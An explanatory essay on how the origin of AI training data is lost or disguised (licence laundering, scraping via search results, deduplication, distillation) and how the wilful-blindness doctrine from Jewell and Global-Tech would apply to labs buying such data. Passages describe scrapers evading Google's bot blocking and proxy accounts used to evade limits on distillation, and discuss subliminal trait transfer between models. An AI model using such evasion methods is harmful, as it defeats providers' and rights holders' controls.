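# Wilful blindness and disguised origins in the supply of AI training data

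## What labs buy, from whom, and what the law can ask them to know

Training data is the text, images, code, recordings and worked examples that an artificial-intelligence model learns from. The companies that build the largest models (the labs) collect some of it themselves and get the rest from other firms and public collections. Others may have copied, filtered, rewritten or resold that data several times before a lab receives it. Data's provenance is the record of where it came from, who handled it and on what terms. Data has a laundered provenance when that record has been lost or replaced with a cleaner-looking one, whether or not anyone intended it.

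A lab that trains on data of doubtful origin can often truthfully say that it did not know where the data came from. How far this protects the lab depends on the law. Under some laws the buyer's knowledge is irrelevant, while under others a court considers what a sensible buyer would have found out. Many laws also treat wilful blindness as equal to knowledge. A buyer is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

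*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) sorts the data that labs use into four kinds: data from a company's own products and users, data licensed from others, public or scraped material, and synthetic data generated by AI systems. Nobody has a firm figure for the trade in it. Quartz (2026) cited a projection of $4.44 billion for training datasets in 2026, while Slator's *Data-for-AI Market Report* gives about $9.3 billion, which includes managed services and specialised platforms. The lower figure looks too low given the revenue of one supplier, Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to write and grade training material. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, and by June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*,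 relayed those figures from a financial document that The Information had reported on.

### The route from source to model

Data reaches a lab by many routes. A long route has six stages: the original source, a collector or scraper, a curator, a hosting site or broker, an annotation vendor with its subcontractors, and the lab. Everyone between the source and the lab is an intermediary.

The original source is whoever made the data, such as a journalist, a forum user or a hospital. The documents at this stage are terms of service, a licence notice or perhaps a consent form. Creators are seldom paid. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. HarperCollins split its $5,000 a title equally with its authors, while Reddit's users got nothing from the $60 million a year that Google pays for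 their posts. A payment leaves an invoice and a named payee, so creators who aren't paid tend to drop out of the records at the first sale.

The next source is scraping, in which a program copies web pages automatically. The non-profit Common Crawl gives away its collection of billions of scraped pages. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes scraping as usually indiscriminate and unilateral, because it collects public-domain text, copyrighted work and personal data together, without the website's agreement. Each page comes with little more than its address and the date it was copied.

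Curators clean raw collections of web pages to make them usable. Google's C4 and the OSCAR corpus from Inria, the French computing institute, both derive from Common Crawl, with duplicates, error messages and abusive text removed. The curator writes a description of the result and often attaches a licence, which may cover only the compilation and give no rights in the pages it contains.

A curated dataset may then sit on a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where anyone can download it, or it may go to a broker. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines data brokers as centralised parties that aggregate datasets, often from proprietary sources, and sell them. The leading labs have not confirmed buying from brokers, though there are several allegations that they do. Large platforms play a similar part when they license their users' posts in bulk. Large sums and formal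 contracts first appear at this stage, and a careful buyer has the seller warrant that it holds the rights it is selling. Outsiders see little of these contracts. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed deals and found no price for 57 of them; in eight, even the buyer was undisclosed. They also write that aggregators often strip out information about the creators before they sell.

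The data on sale has become more private. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has been looking for failed or acquired start-ups to buy their code, Slack conversations, emails, shared files and recorded meetings, with offers as high as several hundred thousand dollars. The employees who wrote those messages are not parties to the sale. In China, labs pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work, according to industry sources cited in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

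Annotation vendors sell the labour of workers who label existing data, rank a model's answers, or write new examples. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about these workers, describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She found Mercor through an advertisement from a firm named Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting from $45 an hour. She signed a contract, accepted a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people who were writing questions a chatbot user might ask, ideal answers to them, and lists of what makes an answer good. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

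Data of this kind should have the best provenance records of any data labs buy, because someone signed a contract and was paid for every item. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the properties of a labelled dataset depend on the version of the instructions, the pool of annotators and the policy for settling disagreements, so a full record would include these too. But the vendor holds these records, and the lab may have only the data file and an invoice unless the purchase contract gives it a right to see them.

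*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of supply-chain record that a lab could keep: how and from whom the data was collected, consent, licensing, vendors, contracts, the workers and their pay, and the chain of earlier datasets. It names an existing disclosure law for only the first three. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers to publish a summary that covers collection and licensing. Such statements are hard to check from outside, because questioning a finished model will not reveal whether anyone consented.

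A lab also cannot tell by reading a dataset whether the seller had any right to it, because the data does not show its licences, copyright clearance or consents. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this legal opacity. Labs do test whether a dataset is useful by training with and without it, and 虎嗅网 reports that some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Labs therefore already have ways to judge suppliers, and could extend them to check where the data came from.

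Checks on origin would be easiest at a chokepoint, a stage where a few firms handle most of the goods, and annotation may be one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from news articles, press releases and company blogs. It shows one vendor, Scale AI, supplying data work to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta at one time or another. The evidence is partial, since public documents omit private deals and the search started from large model developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, so a duty on a vendor could affect labs that the vendor's own government cannot regulate. Scraped data has no such chokepoint, because anyone can run a scraper.

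### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose a lab pays a reseller $500,000 for 50,000 legal questions with model answers. The reseller says practising lawyers wrote the answers, but a scraper copied half of them from a subscription service for law firms, whose terms forbid copying. Whether the lab has broken a given rule depends on the state of mind that rule requires. The table lists these states of mind roughly from easiest to hardest to prove.

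| Standard | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The lab did the forbidden act, such as copying the answers; what it knew or should have known is irrelevant. |
| Negligence | A reasonable buyer would have made checks that the lab skipped, and those checks would have exposed the copying. |
| Reason to know | A reasonable person with the information the lab already had would have inferred the copying. |
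| Recklessness | The lab was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the answers were copies, and bought them anyway. |
| Wilful blindness | The lab believed it highly probable that the answers were copies and deliberately avoided confirming it. |
| Actual knowledge | Someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the lab knew that the answers were copies. |

*Introduction to Tort Law*, a textbook chapter, divides civil wrongs into intentional, negligent and strict-liability wrongs. Finer distinctions come largely from criminal law and particular statutes. One purchase can fall under several rules with different standards.

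An honest belief that the reseller was telling the truth defeats a charge of actual knowledge, wilful blindness or (usually) recklessness, but not one of negligence. In a nineteenth-century English case about a fire, included in the casebook chapter *The Modern Negligence Standard*, the defendant argued that he was not liable if he had acted honestly on his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent man.

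In the example, the lab's price of $10 an item is a red flag, meaning a fact about a transaction that should prompt further inquiry before it goes ahead. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the tasks in Katya's project took several hours each. At two hours an item, genuine lawyers' answers would cost $800 each, or $40 million for the corpus. Even at Katya's $45 an hour, the labour would cost $90 an item. The low price could have an innocent explanation, because most data licences are non-exclusive and a reseller can recover its costs from many customers. It would need nine buyers at the lower wage, which is believable, and eighty at the higher one, which is much less so.

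The price alone might give the lab reason to know. If an engineer then wrote that the answers seemed to come from a paid service, and the lab bought them anyway, the case would start to look like recklessness. If a manager replied that she should not raise it with the reseller, that would point towards wilful blindness. The reseller's knowledge does not automatically count as the lab's, so each added intermediary further separates the lab from the people who know where the data came from.

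The choice of standard also determines how much a lab gains from ignorance. If only actual knowledge counts, a lab does best to ask its suppliers nothing, because any answer on file could become evidence against it. Strict liability removes that advantage, but it also catches labs that made every available check and still missed the copying, which will happen when no inspection can reveal the data's legal status. A negligence standard rewards due diligence, meaning the checks a buyer makes before and during a purchase and the record it keeps of them, but it works only if courts or regulators can say which checks a reasonable buyer of data would make.

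### Unlawfully acquired, prohibited and hazardous data

All of this assumes that something was wrong with how the answers were obtained. Origin can also matter for two other reasons, and a rule that addresses one of the three may not address the others.

Unlawfully acquired data is material that somebody took in breach of copyright, contract, confidentiality or data-protection law. The content may be ordinary. The objection is only to how the data was acquired, and permission from the right person would often have removed that objection. Constantin and colleagues give the example of Meta, which downloaded copyrighted books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Using the same books under licence would not have raised this problem.

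Prohibited data is data that the law forbids a party to hold, acquire or train on. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. A licence doesn't make it lawful for a lab to hold them, and neither does a complete chain of invoices. Provenance matters here mostly because it can indicate whether a collection is likely to contain prohibited data.

Hazardous data may be lawful to hold but could give a model dangerous capabilities. The 50,000 questions might concern the laboratory handling of dangerous viruses, and qualified, well-paid microbiologists might have written every answer under contract. The consents would be in order and nobody's copyright would be at stake, but paperwork that satisfied a copyright lawyer would not reduce the hazard. The lab would also learn very little from an accurate label such as "biology questions, expert-written".

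Few laws yet forbid training on hazardous data as such, although researchers have proposed restrictions on some biological data. Disclosure rules do not make up for this. Shen and colleagues list thirteen kinds of information that a developer might disclose about a dataset's content and supply, and none of them concerns dangerous capabilities. Much of the question for hazardous data is therefore how to write a new rule.

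A lab cannot tell by reading a corpus whether the data was stolen, but it can search the corpus for hazardous content, at some cost and with some errors. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for hazardous data than for stolen data, at least where the content is recognisable, and such a rule could fairly be stricter about it. The drafters would still have to decide which firm in the chain must make the search, what that firm must establish about its suppliers, and how far ignorance is an excuse. Legislators have already made these choices, in different ways, for minerals from war zones, illegally logged timber and goods bound for sanctioned countries.

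## How the origin of a dataset is lost or disguised

A dataset's origin can be lost at any handover on the way to a lab. Someone may attach a new licence, a non-profit may collect the data, or a scraper may copy it from somewhere other than its source. A curator may mix it with other material, and a person or a model may rewrite it. How much the buyer can still find out varies widely, and several of these steps happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

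### Relabelling

For data that anyone can download, the licence is often the only statement of rights a buyer sees. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Some other licences forbid commercial use, and share-alike licences require derived works to carry the same terms. A work with no licence is the most restricted, because its author keeps all rights by default.

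Relabelling starts with a dataset that has no licence or a restrictive one, and ends with a model or application under a permissive label. The buyer sees only the last label unless they look up the earlier ones. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for instance, has an Apache-2.0 label on Hugging Face, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Its makers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

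*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is. The study started from Hugging Face models whose makers had named their training data, searched GitHub for programs that load those models, and recorded the licence label at each stage. This produced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. The study sorted the licences into seven categories by the obligations they impose, and measured two forms of what it calls licence laundering. In "unknown laundering", an item has no declared licence but a later item in the chain has a definite one. In "category laundering", a licence from one category replaces a licence from another.

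They found that 62.3 per cent of the chains passed through at least one item with no declared licence. That figure includes chains in which only the final application lacked one, so it overstates the laundering. In 91,067 chains, or 39 per cent, an unlicensed item was followed by one with a definite licence label. Most of these cases trace to a few popular datasets. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the handovers in which an unlicensed dataset fed a licensed model. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fed 243 models in the sample, 208 of which carry a licence. Settling the rights in a few such collections would therefore resolve much of the problem.

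Even where every item in a chain had a licence, 37.5 per cent of chains dropped at least one licence category. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, while no category with heavier obligations reached 7 per cent. Share-alike terms, for example, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. Habit probably explains some of this contrast, because a developer who puts an MIT label on everything will appear to preserve a permissive licence without having looked at it.

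Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels. Losing a label does not always breach a legal obligation, because courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The sample also covers only popular items whose makers disclosed their training data, and nobody knows whether those makers are more or less careful than others.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a February 2026 audit of permissive labels by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, found that only 7.1 per cent of some 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets. A buyer who wanted to check the upstream licences of the other 92.9 per cent would not know which datasets to look up.

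The February audit also suggests how records can be lost unintentionally. Among datasets with a permissive label, 96.5 per cent lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. On GitHub, 74.2 per cent of the applications had both. GitHub users usually put a licence file beside their code, while Hugging Face uploaders record the licence as an entry on the description page. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists; only seven of 462 items from fifteen prominent publishers were complete. The audit also found 58 cases of a model trained on a fully documented dataset, and the model's publisher kept the dataset's copyright notice in only 16 of them.

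Books3 went through both kinds of laundering. It contained 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, and circulated under an MIT license label although no rights holder had given permission. Developers then trained models on it, including Meta's LLaMA and Bloomberg's BloombergGPT, and released them under their own terms. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books. A lab that read only the Books3 label would have thought the books were free to use, but if it had opened a few files it would have found novels still on sale, which is a red flag even when a dataset has a permissive label.

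### Collection by a non-profit

In *AI Data Laundering*, the technology writer Andy Baio (2022) used the phrase "data laundering" for a different practice. He argued that companies avoid accountability, and perhaps liability, by leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies. It was unclear then whether training on copyrighted work infringes copyright, but Baio thought infringement was harder to argue when the data collection and training were non-commercial.

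One example was Make-A-Video, a video generator from Meta. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, built a search engine for its training clips, which university researchers had gathered from a seller of stock footage. Another was LAION, a German non-profit that published a huge dataset of links to captioned images but advised against using it for finished industrial products. Knowing Machines' *Models All The Way* points out that the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion trained on the dataset anyway.

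Some research datasets are made from copyrighted material on the open web, often with a paper describing how their makers built them. The buyer can see much of where the material came from. Anyone could follow LAION's links back to the pictures, for example. But presenting the material as a research dataset changes the stated purpose of the copying, and therefore which legal exceptions might cover the person who did it.

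Several lawyers doubted that Baio's pattern called for a new rule. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the US Copyright Office that the source of a project's funding has no meaningful role in fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, takes a middle position. The Office would ask whether the particular use serves a commercial purpose, whatever the user's legal form. A non-profit that sells access to its dataset is acting commercially, while a company that publishes a research model may not be. When one body gives data to another, the Office considers the money passing between them relevant to whether the arrangement hides a commercial benefit.

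The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures, and in December 2025 the Hamburg Court of Appeal dismissed his claim. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the court let LAION rely on the exception for scientific research even though commercial developers may use the dataset, because those developers have no decisive influence over LAION. The website of Kneschke's agency prohibited such copying in ordinary prose, but the court held that a reservation of rights must be machine-readable. The case is now pending at the Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

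Baio's argument therefore describes the collector's position better than the lab's. The Hamburg ruling covers the making of the dataset and leaves open whether a company may train on it. A lab that downloads the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own defence. The non-profit can shield the lab only to the extent that a court attributes the collector's purpose to the lab. Both the Copyright Office and the Hamburg judges would first look at who paid for the work or controlled it.

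### Scraping through someone else's results

A scraper that a website has blocked can look for the same text elsewhere. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York that October, alleges that three scraping services, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, collected its users' posts from Google's search results. Google pays Reddit for the right to show the posts, and uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated visitors out. According to Reddit, the services got past SearchGuard by sending requests through large numbers of borrowed internet addresses and imitating ordinary browsers. According to figures Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena, they accessed about three billion results pages in the first thirteen days of July 2025.

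The fourth defendant is Perplexity, an AI search company and a customer of SerpApi. Perplexity told Reddit in 2024 that it was not training models on Reddit's content, and the complaint concerns retrieval, in which a program looks up text to answer a user's question. A company could collect training data the same way, and SerpApi has advertised this use.

Scraping turns a results page that Google meant for human readers into a file of snippets. The buyer still sees that the words came from Reddit but does not see Reddit's terms, and Reddit cannot see who is collecting its text. To find out, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit says Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours.

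Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its defence that merely buying scraped data does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American statute against breaking digital locks. The company also argued that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing.

On 31 July 2026 the court allowed most of Reddit's claims under that statute to go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's law-firm summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity broke the lock itself, because it set the search parameters and ran the queries. That reasoning does not obviously apply to a lab that buys a finished dataset from a scraper, since the lab runs no queries. The court was also deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

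Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects to this theory on the grounds that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. The court answered that the statute lets "any person injured" sue, and that Reddit had written tens of thousands of the posts and comments itself. In July, a California judge dismissed a similar suit by Google because Google had not set out the terms of its licences. Southern (2026), in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*, reports that Google refiled in August with those terms added. Written conditions on access thus helped Reddit, as the law blog internetcases also concludes from the ruling.

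### Mixing and deduplication

Curators usually merge datasets to improve them. They combine several collections, each with its own description, into one large corpus with a new name. The buyer sees that name and perhaps a list of the source collections and their proportions.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, further damages the records. If a magazine article appears in a licensed archive, a web crawl and a pirate collection, the program keeps one copy, perhaps the first it processes, and deletes the others along with whatever information the curator had about them. The surviving record may point to the licensed archive even though the curator also took the pirated copy, or to the pirate collection even though a licence existed. Programs that strip out repeated lines can also remove copyright notices, because a notice that appears on every page of a website looks like clutter.

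Books3 seems to have reached Adobe this way too. The author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe in December 2025 over SlimLM, a family of small language models for phones. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025) quotes her allegation that Adobe trained on SlimPajama, which the chip company Cerebras had derived from RedPajama. A later complaint, *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026), alleges that RedPajama contains Books3. If the plaintiffs are right, the pirated books reached Adobe under a third name, SlimPajama, in a dataset that Cerebras presented as cleaned and deduplicated.

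By Lyon's account, Cerebras openly described SlimPajama as a version of RedPajama, so a buyer could have traced its ancestry by name in an afternoon. When a vendor mixes data privately and publishes no such description, the buyer must either ask the vendor or run technical tests on the data.

### Rewriting and distillation

Rewriting a text removes the wording by which an owner or a filter would recognise it. A textbook or a subscription database can be turned into new text on the same subject. People can do this, as with the legal memos that the start-up Ross Intelligence commissioned, but a language model does it far more cheaply. The buyer sees a file described as original or synthetic. A useful record of its origin would include the model, the prompts and the source texts, none of which is visible in the output.

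In distillation, one model, the teacher, answers a large number of questions, and a developer trains another model, the student, on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Providers commonly forbid customers to use distillation to build a competitor, and they can close an account that sends suspicious volumes of questions. An intermediary can get round this by spreading the questions over many accounts in other people's names and then selling the answers. The accounts look to the provider like unrelated customers, and the lab receives questions and answers that do not show where they came from. The Copyright Office was thinking partly of such transfers when it included synthetic data and model weights among the things that might pass between firms to obscure a commercial benefit. One proposed rule would go further and treat synthetic data as having any legal taint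 that its source has.

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader of the data would notice. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the cat more often than it had before training. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely related ones, and generally did not appear otherwise.

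Later work makes the effect look fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on small open models. LoRA is a form of training that reduces computation by keeping the model's original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to them. With a favourable number of adjustments and the same opening instructions in training and testing, a student model whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. With no opening instructions in the test, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent. When Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

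OpenAI's models had shown the effect reliably in the 2025 experiments, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results do not settle what happens in larger systems. They weaken the case for treating every synthetic dataset as a possible carrier of hidden traits, but inspecting a dataset's content still cannot rule out such a trait. A lab worried about this would need to know which model produced the data and whether that model shares a base model with the lab's own, and resale through proxy accounts removes that information.

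### Deliberate disguise and ordinary loss

A record can be missing for an innocent reason or a guilty one, and the buyer can't see the difference. Someone who uploaded a dataset of books under an MIT label may have picked the first item on a menu, or may have known that the books were stolen. Neither licence audit measured intent, so nobody knows how much of the laundering they found was deliberate.

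Whether a dataset's origin was lost or disguised matters in law, but more under some rules than others. Liability for copying a protected work is strict, so an innocent loss of records is no defence to the basic claim. Knowledge matters more to defences such as fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office considers that knowingly using a dataset of pirated works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. Some rights holders had asked the Office to also count against developers what they should have known.

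Evidence of disguise is usually something a person did. Reddit's complaint cites SerpApi's advice to customers on sending false browser details, and its promise that they need not care about Google's blocks. The complaint also alleges that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The published facts about SlimPajama include nothing comparable, and its makers named their source.

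Intent can also differ between parties in the same supply chain. A curator may lose a licence notice by accident, a broker may notice the gap and say nothing, and a lab may decide not to ask. In that case, the curator's lack of intent would not protect the lab.

A blank licence field is weak evidence of wilful blindness because blank fields are so common. If most supply chains contain one, a lab that buys data with no declared licence has reason to ask questions, but not yet grounds to believe that this particular dataset was stolen. A prosecutor or claimant would need something more specific, such as the low price or the engineer's warning in the earlier example, or a seller who refused to name its sources.

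## The test for wilful blindness, applied to a company

A suspiciously low price, or a seller who refuses to name its sources, counts against a lab in court only if it helps to prove the lab's state of mind. American judges developed the test for wilful blindness in cases about smuggled marijuana, illegal betting and a copied deep fryer. They still disagree about whether a buyer who suspects something and does nothing is wilfully blind. The test is harder to apply to a company, because the suspicion may be spread over several people.

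### From a car boot to a deep fryer

In a bar in Tijuana, a stranger who called himself Ray offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana hidden behind a partition in the boot. Jewell's friend refused the same offer and later testified that it hadn't sounded right. Jewell accepted. According to a drug agent, he admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot. He found nothing and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. At trial he said he had noticed an empty space in the boot but had not investigated it.

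In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Jewell's conviction for "knowingly" importing and possessing marijuana. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict him even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The majority reasoned that people commonly say they "know" things of which they are less than certain, and that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. It also considered incentives, since many drug couriers could truthfully swear that they had never confirmed what they were carrying, and a rule requiring positive knowledge would acquit every one of them whom a jury believed.

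The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for legislatures. Under that section, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The section does not require that he tried to stay ignorant.

The drafters applied this definition to existing facts and left out the future results of a person's conduct. For hazardous data, that limit would matter a good deal. Whether a corpus contains instructions for growing a dangerous virus is an existing fact, but whether a model trained on it will help somebody grow one is a future result. (The definition of knowledge in American export-control rules does reach future events.)

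Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability of drugs, and must acquit him if he actually believed there were none. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico who chooses not to find out what is in a gift-wrapped package from his mother before carrying it home. The child is innocent because he has no reason to suspect anything. The majority conceded in a footnote that the jury should have heard both points more directly, but found that the judge's wording implied them.

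*Jewell* left open what counts as avoidance. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented his house near Chicago to an acquaintance from a betting ring, which used it to take bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off Janis's route to work, so he could easily have stopped to see what his tenants were doing, but he never did. The trial judge gave the jury what American lawyers call an ostrich instruction, which allowed it to infer knowledge if Janis strongly suspected what was happening and avoided finding out because he feared what he would learn.

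In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner held that the instruction was a mistake, and Janis got a new trial. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. Posner would have decided differently if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. He also accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, when a person suppresses his normal curiosity by an effort of will. His example was an earlier defendant who must have believed that some Scotch whisky was stolen and resolutely refused to find out. This distinction is hard to apply because an observer can't tell suppressed curiosity from a lack of it.

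The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011. SEB, a French manufacturer, had invented a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool because an air gap separated the metal pot from a plastic housing. It patented the fryer in the United States in 1991 and sold it successfully there. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers.

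Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer carried no American patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack these markings, since he was a named inventor on numerous American patents. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started shipping that month, and Sunbeam was able to undercut SEB's price.

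SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha heard of the suit in April and then sold the fryers to two more American retailers. SEB settled with Sunbeam and then sued Pentalpha, partly for inducing its customers to infringe the patent. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of any patent until April 1998. The appeals court held that it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent.

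The Supreme Court ruled for SEB by eight votes to one, but on different reasoning. It held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that wilful blindness can supply the knowledge. Wilful blindness has two requirements:

- the defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true;
- the defendant took "deliberate actions" to keep from finding out.

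"Deliberate indifference to a known risk" met neither requirement. A person can know of a risk that is far from highly probable, and can be indifferent to it without trying to stay ignorant. The Court wanted to keep wilful blindness separate from recklessness.

The evidence against Pentalpha satisfied the stricter test anyway. Pentalpha had thought the fryer good enough to copy and had chosen an unmarked model to copy from. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, gave most weight to the company's decision not to tell its lawyer about the copying. He could think of no motive for this except to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability. When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that patent searches are not easy.

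*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but appeals courts have since used its definition of wilful blindness in criminal cases too. A practical lesson from the case is that if a lab asks outside counsel to clear a corpus but withholds an engineer's note that the answers look copied, the clearance letter will not protect the lab and may become the best evidence that it did not want to know.

England had the doctrine first. The criminal-law scholar Glanville Williams, whom the *Jewell* majority quoted, wrote that English law treats a person as knowing if he becomes suspicious and deliberately does not inquire because he wants to remain ignorant. The leading English authority, according to *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, is *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986). In Canada, the Supreme Court held in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a rape case, that a person is wilfully blind if he becomes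 aware of the need for some inquiry and declines to make it because he does not want to know the truth. In both countries a deliberate failure to ask can be enough, whereas the test in *Global-Tech* refers to deliberate actions.

### Three labs buy the same corpus

In the earlier example, a reseller offered 50,000 legal questions with answers at $10 each, and a scraper had copied half of the answers from a subscription service. Suppose three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each buy the corpus, and a vendor manager at each lab notices the price.

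Alder's manager asks who wrote the answers. The reseller sends her a signed statement and the names of forty lawyers, all invented, and she believes it. Birch's manager thinks the answers are very probably copied, but signs the contract without asking. Cedar's manager thinks the same, learns that the reseller normally delivers a list of sources with its files, and tells the reseller to leave the list out.

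| Lab | *Global-Tech* | Model Penal Code | England and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: asks and is lied to | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Birch: suspects and does not ask | Disputed | Met | Met, if the manager kept quiet in order not to know |
| Cedar: suspects and refuses the list | Met | Met | Met, if the manager refused the list in order not to know |

Alder avoids a finding of wilful blindness because its manager believed the answer she was given. Asking alone would not have been enough, since Jewell searched the glove box and Pentalpha paid for a legal opinion, and both still lost. If Alder's manager had looked at the forty names and thought they were probably made up, she would be in the same position as Birch's manager, with a false statement on file. Her honest belief would not protect Alder under strict liability, or under a negligence rule if a reasonable buyer would have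 phoned a few of the lawyers.

Courts would disagree about Birch. Its manager resembles Janis, who never turned down the side street, and on Posner's approach a failure to ask counts as avoidance only if she made an effort to suppress her curiosity. Birch's usual practice could change that result. If it normally opens a sample of every dataset it buys, and the manager told her staff to skip this one, she made such an effort, just as Janis would have if he had changed his route to work.

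Other American courts have required less. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has held that a defendant's failure to question overwhelmingly suspicious circumstances can itself establish avoidance. In 2004 the Eighth Circuit called ignorance deliberate where the defendant had notice that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". The U.S. Supreme Court cited that decision in *Global-Tech* as one of those it thought agreed on the two requirements. It is therefore unclear whether the Court meant the phrase "deliberate actions" to excuse a buyer who merely fails to ask questions.

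Birch could also win on the other requirement. Its manager might say that she saw a real chance of copying but thought it more likely that the reseller was selling to many customers. That would be recklessness at most. None of these tests sets a numerical threshold for a high probability. Her state of mind would have to be proved from the price, her messages and her habits with other vendors.

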